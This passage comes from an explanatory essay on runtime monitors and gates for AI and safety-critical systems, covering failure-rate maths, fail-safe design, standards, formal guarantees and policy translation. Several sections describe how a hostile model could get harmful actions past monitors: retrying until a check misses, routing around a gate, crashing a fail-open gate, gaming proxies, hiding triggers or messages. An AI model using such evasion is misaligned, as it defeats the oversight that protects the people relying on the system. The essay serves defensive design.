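This is 10.9 percent of all failures instead of 1 percent, so a dangerous failure gets through about once in 9,200 hours, nearly 11 times as often as in the first calculation.

In general, if the system fails at rate λ, the monitor misses a share m of ordinary failures, and a share β of failures blinds it, the rate of dangerous failures that get through is

λ·[β + (1 − β)·m].

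The table gives the average number of hours between such failures when λ is one per 1,000 hours:

| Failures that also blind the monitor (β) | Monitor misses 1 in 100 | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 50,300 | 91,000 |
| 10% | 9,170 | 9,910 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the monitor and the AI system fail independently, making the monitor ten times better makes the whole system ten times safer. When β is 10 percent, the same improvement lengthens the time between failures by only 8 percent. Giving the monitor its own camera would then help much more than improving its software.

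The system and its monitor can also fail together without sharing any parts, if the same conditions are hard for both. Suppose a car drives for a million hours, 10 percent of them in fog. Its driving system fails 1,000 times, 900 in fog and 100 in clear weather. The monitor misses 9.1 percent of failures in fog and 0.1 percent in clear weather. If engineers test it with artificial faults spread evenly over all the hours, they will measure a miss rate of 1 percent and expect it to miss 10 of the 1,000 failures. It will actually miss about 82, because most of the failures happen in fog, where the monitor is weakest.

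Engineers could find this error by testing the monitor on the system's actual failures, or by testing it separately in each kind of weather. But they may have few actual failures to use, especially if the system is new.

These calculations leave out the harm the regulator itself causes. Suppose it intervenes needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and one in 20 of those interventions causes an accident as serious as the ones it should prevent. That adds five accidents per 100,000 hours. Even with full independence, the total is then six. That is still far fewer than the 100 expected without the regulator, but reducing missed failures further would hardly help, because they cause only one of the six.

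### Failing open or failing closed

Designers must also decide what happens when the regulator stops working. A gate *fails open* if it then lets every action through, and *fails closed* if it blocks them all. For example, the electric lock on an emergency exit should release in a power cut so that people can leave, while the lock on a bank vault should stay shut.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tool calls while its gate is out of order, and one of them is a forbidden payment that would lose the company €10,000. If the gate fails open, every call goes through and the company loses the €10,000. If it fails closed, it blocks the payment but also the 999 permitted calls. Failing closed is cheaper if each delayed call costs €5 (€4,995 in total), but failing open is cheaper if each costs €20 (€19,980 in total).

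This comparison assumes that the gate breaks at random. An attacker who can crash a gate that fails open can send any number of forbidden calls. If the gate fails closed, crashing it stops the service but does not let those calls through. Reddy and colleagues' airline gates fail open, which is reasonable for an accidental bug but would be a weakness against someone who knew how to trigger the bug.

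One system can use both methods. A gate for an office assistant might fail open for reading a public web page and fail closed for deleting files or sending money. If the gate failed, the assistant could then continue some of its work but could not take the most dangerous actions.

Blocking every command may not be safe when a machine is moving. Train brakes can fail closed, since a loss of air pressure applies them and stops the train. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the redesigned MCAS turns itself off when its readings conflict and leaves control with the pilots. Neither stopping nor pulling over was safe for Cruise's car in every situation, so the software had to choose according to what had happened. A perception fault could therefore lead it to choose a dangerous fallback.

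CrowdStrike's monitor crashed the computers it was protecting. Its users had not chosen this kind of failure, which was neither failing open nor failing closed in the usual sense. For a hospital, losing access to patient records may be more dangerous than running a computer for an hour without one layer of protection against attacks.

### What NASA recommends

Brat and Pai require the fallback, like the monitor, to keep working in conditions that make the main system fail. They ask for the monitor to be independent of the main system only "to the extent possible", which allows some sharing. For example, both may need to measure the same speed or draw power from the same aircraft. Developers must identify and manage those dependencies.

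Under the recommendations, developers should also work out how the monitor itself could contribute to an accident, reduce that risk, and include any remaining risk in the safety analysis of the whole system. For MCAS, this would have meant analysing how a false angle reading would affect the pilots' displays and the stabiliser together.

Brat and Pai want monitors to confirm that their inputs are valid. A range check could have rejected the Ethiopian sensor's reading of 75 degrees, an implausible angle for an airliner in normal flight. It might not have rejected Lion Air's error of 21 degrees, because the resulting angle could be physically possible. Catching that error also required a comparison with another sensor. The Qantas accident shows that engineers have to test such a comparison against changing errors as well as constant ones.

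Several other recommendations address faults seen in these cases. A monitor should not be vulnerable to errors such as reading or writing outside its allotted memory, or interfere with correct behaviour of the main system. Multiple monitors should be consistent with one another, which Uber failed to achieve with its own system and Volvo's. Regulators should record data for use after an accident.

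Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may need to raise more false alarms. This makes sense when a false alarm does little harm, but it becomes dangerous if people respond by switching the monitor off or if the alarm triggers a harmful action. Brat and Pai therefore also recommend weighing the benefit of a successful response against the harm of a failed one.

These are preliminary recommendations for civil aviation, and they don't specify how independent a monitor has to be. The factor β in the earlier calculation is one way to express the degree of independence.

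### The integrity levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), which set numerical reliability targets for protective functions. For functions needed at most once a year, the level limits the chance that the function fails when needed. For functions needed more often or continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

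| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

With yearly tests, the stop mechanism described earlier is out of order 5 percent of the time, which puts it in the SIL 1 range. Monthly tests bring that down to 0.4 percent, in the SIL 2 range. The monitor in the independence example belongs in the right-hand column, because a system that fails every 1,000 hours needs it almost nine times a year.

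A designer chooses the protection's safety integrity level (SIL) based on how much it must reduce the risk. Suppose a machine without protection would have a fatal accident once in 50 years, and the owner considers one in 10,000 years acceptable. The protection may then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which calls for SIL 2.

The standard includes a method for estimating β from features such as physical separation, different technology and staff training. For sensors and actuators, the result is between 1 and 10 percent. A higher β reduces the benefit of duplication. Two sensors that each fail 1 percent of the time would both fail only 0.01 percent of the time if their failures were independent. With a β of 10 percent, shared causes alone disable both about 0.1 percent of the time, ten times as often.

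These numbers work best for parts that wear out or break at random. A software error occurs every time the same conditions arise, so the standard also requires methods for preventing and finding mistakes during development. Stricter levels require more rigorous methods. A low measured failure rate would not by itself have qualified CrowdStrike's program, since the fatal combination of inputs had never come up before.

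The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence as a way to correct faults during operation, and recommends against it for SIL 2 and above. A designer can still put a conventional safety function around a neural network. But if a second neural network is the monitor, the designer has to justify its reliability in some other way.

### Backup plans in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets less specific requirements. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their robustness may come from "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Article 14 requires human oversight suited to the system's risks, including, where appropriate, a way to stop the system in a safe state.

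The wording lets developers decide what a suitable backup is. A second copy of the same model would provide some redundancy if one server broke, but both copies would probably make the same mistake about an unusual image, much as Ariane 5's two navigation units failed on the same number. The Act does not set a value for β or for the chance that a backup fails when needed.

The requirement for a safe state is more useful than one for a stop button alone, because it makes developers consider what the system is doing when it stops. They would still have to show that the state is safe in the circumstances where someone might use the button. Cruise's car was most dangerous while trying to reach a state its designers considered safe.

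These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

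## Can the safety case rest on the regulator alone?

A company might replace the model that runs its robots several times a year. If engineers had to show that the whole system was safe each time, their evidence would always lag behind the product. The Simplex proof holds for any primary controller, so the *safety case*, the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use, might need to cover only the regulator. The company could then change the model without redoing the safety case.

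### When the model can be replaced freely

The basic Simplex proof assumes one proposed command per cycle and accurate knowledge of the machine's state. Learned controllers often propose many actions, and their monitors often work with noisy or incomplete information. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that the promise still holds under three conditions:

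1. The model can act only through the gate.
2. Engineers have shown in advance that the fallback keeps the system within its limits, apart from a small known risk.
3. Before each decision, the monitor certifies a whole set of actions at once. Every action in the set must keep the system within its limits and leave the fallback able to take over.

The chance of breaking a limit is then at most the risk that remains in the fallback proof, plus the chance that the certified set contains a bad action, summed over all decisions. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions, the set contains a bad action at most once in 100,000 decisions, and the fallback proof leaves a risk of 0.1 percent. The total is at most 1 percent plus 0.1 percent, or 1.1 percent.

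This sum has no term for the model, so the bound holds even if someone installs a hostile model halfway through the run, and even if that model has access to the exact state of the machine and every sensor error. A poor model makes the system less useful, because the gate rejects more of its proposals and the fallback takes over more often.

Software agents can easily break the first condition. If an agent's payment tool has a gate but the agent can also run code that contacts the bank, the gate does not limit payments. A rule that skips the check whenever the model reports high confidence has the same effect, since the model could always report it. A model may safely suggest removing actions from the certified set, because a smaller set is still safe.

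The proof also covers only one gate on one route to action. Wan and colleagues note that several gates on separate routes would need a new analysis. An office assistant with email, files and payments may well have several such gates.

### Why checking one proposal at a time fails

Many gates test each proposal separately, as the model judges in the agent experiments did. Suppose such a test misses 5 percent of forbidden actions, and an agent keeps proposing forbidden actions until one passes. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that it blocks n proposals in a row is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that one gets through within n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

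| Forbidden proposals | Chance that one passes, independent errors (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 64 | 100 |
| 50 | 92 | 100 |

In the worst case, each error affects a different proposal, so the chances add up. If the test makes the same mistake about every proposal, the chance stays at 5 percent however often the agent tries. The risk can grow even if the agent isn't hostile, because some planners routinely retry after every rejection, or generate 50 candidates and carry out the first one that passes.

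A certified set avoids this problem. The barrier rule v ≤ 0.5·d allows a robot 4 metres from a wall to approach at any speed up to 2 metres per second. If the distance reading is dangerously wrong 5 percent of the time, so is the permitted range. This holds whether the network proposes one speed or 50, because the filter compares all of them with the same range. The total risk still grows with each decision, so a real robot would need a much better sensor.

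Wan and colleagues therefore recommend confining all the uncertainty to the estimate of the system's state and making the rest of the check a fixed calculation. That estimate can be much less reliable as a whole than it is for any single quantity. If a monitor tracks 13 quantities with independent errors, and each has a 95 percent chance of lying within its stated range, the chance that all 13 do is only 51 percent.

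The daily payment cap in Ray's example works like the speed limit, since it permits any amount up to what remains of the allowance. A regulator that judges emails can't be given a similar range of permitted actions, because nobody can list every harmless email in advance. Its designer could allow only a few attempts and lower the miss rate for each, as in Ray's calculation for long tasks. But that limits the total risk only if the emails are fixed beforehand, and an agent that learned from each rejection might still get more harmful emails through.

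### States the monitor cannot tell apart

Certifying a set requires enough information to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. Suppose a clinic's assistant may advise a patient to take a second tablet, which is safe for most people but dangerous for someone with kidney disease. The monitor has access only to the patient's messages, which may not mention the disease.

Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every possible gate in this position:

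α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the chance that the gate approves the advice when it is dangerous, and β is the chance that the gate refuses the advice when it is safe. The number δ measures how well the monitor's information separates the two kinds of patient, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). It is the largest difference in approval rates between the two that any rule using that information can achieve.

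If the messages give only a weak clue (δ = 0.2) and the clinic wants the gate to approve dangerous advice at most 5 percent of the time, the gate can approve safe advice at most 5 + 20 = 25 percent of the time. It therefore has to refuse at least 75 percent of the patients who could safely have taken the tablet. A more intelligent judge would not help, because the limit comes from how little information the messages contain.

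The clinic still has several ways to operate safely. It could admit only patients whose recent tests show healthy kidneys, which would rule out the dangerous case in advance. It could restrict the assistant to advice that is safe for both kinds of patient, or refer the question to a pharmacist as the fallback. It could also give the monitor the patient's medical record, which would increase δ. More data helps only if it differs between the two cases, so a longer conversation about unrelated topics would not change the limit.

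### Why engineers still want evidence about the model

Engineers who work on run-time assurance generally treat it as an addition to other evidence. Brat and Pai state that developers must still assure the system that a regulator runs beneath, because they have to demonstrate the safety of the whole, and the system and its regulator may interact unexpectedly. Evidence about the system itself is a second defence against such interactions.

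The 2021 version of ASTM F3269 is more permissive. It supports using a regulator with functions that have not gone through aviation's usual development process, but warns designers not to use the regulator to make up for a poor design. Hobbs and colleagues similarly value the freedom to change the primary controller, but say run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in that controller.

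These positions are compatible with the theorem, because its bound describes a model that exploits every error the monitor makes. Suppose the certified set contains a dangerous action in one decision out of 10,000. A hostile model that could recognise those moments would choose the dangerous action every time. An ordinary model might choose it in only 1 percent of those cases, or once in a million decisions. Commercial aviation requires the most serious failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, so a factor of 100 can determine whether a design is acceptable.

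When the company changes the model, only the bound still applies. Engineers can infer little about the new model from evidence that the old one rarely chose dangerous actions, so they have to repeat that part of the safety case unless the bound is low enough by itself.

Demanding more is a problem because nobody knows how to meet aviation's usual obligations for a large neural network. Brat and Pai acknowledge that machine learning raises assurance problems that remain unsolved even with a regulator. Strictly insisting on the old process could therefore keep all such networks out of aircraft, even those that a good regulator would make safe.

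A regulator is sometimes unsuitable. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one when a simple or fully verified controller would do, and also when a failure would endanger neither people nor the mission. In the latter case, a regulator would add cost and require more evidence for certification, with little benefit. Wan and colleagues' conditions imply further cases. For example, a surgical robot halfway through closing an artery may have no safe fallback, and an agent with unrestricted access to a computer may have too many ways to bypass any gate.

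### Proofs against a model of the world

Wan and colleagues assume that someone has already worked out which actions are safe in which states. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals, called *guaranteed safe AI*, that aim to supply this knowledge for powerful AI systems. These proposals need three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. It may also prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

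The first argument for this approach is that testing can miss serious flaws. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also build a trigger into a model and hide it so well that it is practically impossible to find by testing. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

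Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, go further and call proof the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence. They argue that people can require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a short program can check it. That program could be small enough for people to analyse completely, as Anderson's condition requires.

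One objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, which their method at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show accurate models are possible. However, such a model might exist only in the AI's weights, where nobody could check it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead.

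The paper also gives a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one error per million steps, a 1,000-step plan has at least a 99.9 percent chance of being safe. With one error per thousand steps, that lower bound falls to about 37 percent. The proof is the same in both cases, so its value depends on how well people have tested the world model.

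### What the critics doubt

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can obtain a good enough world model or specification for the most serious threats. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk on Mars missions to software. About half of these missions have failed, so on these figures perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

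Dickson argues that biology is harder still, because proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but supports using AI to write verified software.

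Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, answers these criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main reply is that a world model has to be *sound*, meaning that everything it implies is true, but doesn't have to be complete. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be sound without giving the exact temperature. Similarly, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body.

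This greatly reduces the problem, but Ammann notes that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting DNA directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which would need a separate rule. A reader of Dickson's article objected that the original proposals were narrower than he suggests. They included, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That is much easier to specify than a machine that can make nothing harmful, but it does not protect against pathogens missing from the list.

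Ammann also proposes a run-time monitor that compares observations with the world model's predictions and switches to a backup system if they diverge. This design makes sense because a proof holds only while its assumptions do, and the monitor can test some of those assumptions. One reader commented on the post that such monitoring was an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee, which is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee". With a monitor, safety depends on detecting a broken assumption in time, and the speed and distance sensors in the earlier example could not detect oil on the floor in time.

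The two sides come closest to agreeing on scope. Ammann wants to use highly capable AI systems without exposing people to manipulation or hidden messages. One method is to require proof that an answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Another reader asked how much valuable work involves tasks with such answers, and how anyone could write a specification that forbids exploiting human psychology. Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, but she expects it to suit fields that science already describes well, such as controlling electrical grids.

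Dickson also raises a practical problem. A buyer given a proof about a machine has no simple way to tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. Ammann's answer is to combine cryptographic signatures with tamper-resistant hardware, such as the proposed guarantee processors, but that hardware would first have to work.

Dickson accepts that AI can help write proofs, but expects it to give little help with world models and specifications before superintelligence. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft both much sooner, with people auditing the drafts. AI has since made formal proofs much easier to produce, so the more important question is how good its drafts of world models and specifications would be.

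### Turning written rules into formal ones

Dantas and colleagues identify this translation as the bottleneck in making agents safe. They cite a benchmark in which language models translated into PDDL, a formal planning language that describes what each action requires and what it changes. Only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right meaning. Many wrong translations are still grammatically valid, so a verifier can accept one and produce a valid proof about the wrong specification. This single benchmark is weak evidence of how well current models translate other kinds of rules.

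Some of the difficulty comes from ambiguity in the original wording. In the rule "share a record only with the patient or a guardian who has signed the form", it is unclear whether the patient must sign too. A formal rule has to use one reading, and either would pass a grammar check. Even rare mistakes add up in a long policy. If each of 88 rules has a 99 percent chance of correct translation and the errors are independent, the chance that all 88 are right is 41 percent.

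*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that automates the translation of a policy of that length for an agent that works with medical records. In earlier work, researchers had coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand. A language model drafts the rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions. A conventional program then checks for invalid syntax, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a second language model checks whether the meaning is right. The first model revises the rules using both sets of results.

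The researchers applied the finished rules to recordings of earlier runs, which covered three versions of the agent's tools. They also added some rules from the existing software because the policy text did not contain them.

| Recorded runs in which the agent tried to change a record | Runs | Blocked by the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 259 | 253 (98%) |
| Prompts designed to cause violations | 99 | 99 (100%) |

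The table shows that the rules cover a great deal, but they stopped ordinary work almost as often as attacks. Two of the rules that applied most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before changing a record. The test used recordings, in which the agent cannot respond to a block by asking for confirmation and trying again, so it does not show whether a hospital could get its work done with these rules. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage rather than usefulness, and they warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch the protection off.

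The conventional program can prove that two rules contradict each other, but a language model or a person still has to judge whether a rule expresses what the hospital meant. Checking drafts by hand, as people did for Soteria, is a modest amount of work for a fixed policy but more if the rules change every week.

### Harms without a measurable boundary

For some harms, no careful translation exists because nobody can state the limit precisely. The medical-records gate can block a change to a record, but it can't block what the agent says, including harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice as an example of something hard to specify. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would avoid the first problem, but it would require a reliable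 way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

Designers can use a *proxy*, something measurable that usually accompanies the harm. For instance, a gate might block medical answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. A model trained to pass this gate could learn to add that recommendation to dangerous advice. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, by which a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. The better the model is at finding ways to pass, the more accurate the proxy has to be.

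Other harms have no single moment at which a gate could intervene. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes conversations that do damage even though each reply is acceptable, so a monitor that scores one reply at a time can approve them all. A tutor might gradually become too advanced or repetitive, or signs that a user is at risk of self-harm might build up over several messages.

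Ramnauth and colleagues instead use a second model to observe the conversation and filter, redirect or regenerate replies. They have applied the method to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They acknowledge that it gives no absolute formal guarantee, because the observer's estimate of the situation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into tests. The observer is also a learned model, so the safety case again needs evidence about how a neural network behaves.

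Subtly wrong code can pass a gate even though a program can have an exact specification, because the specification may leave out the requirement that matters. Suppose a shop asks an agent to write code for a 20 percent discount, and a gate checks that every price stays between zero and the full price. The agent's code applies the discount twice, so a €100 coat costs €64 instead of €80. The price is within the limits, the program never crashes, and it uses no forbidden file or server. A rule that the price must equal 80 percent of the original would catch the error, but writing that rule is most of the work of writing the program.

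Writing down everything a large program should do can take as much thought as building it. A gate can still limit the damage, for example by applying new code to only 1 percent of orders until someone has compared the results with what customers should have paid. To trust the code beyond that, the shop needs evidence about the code itself or the model that wrote it.
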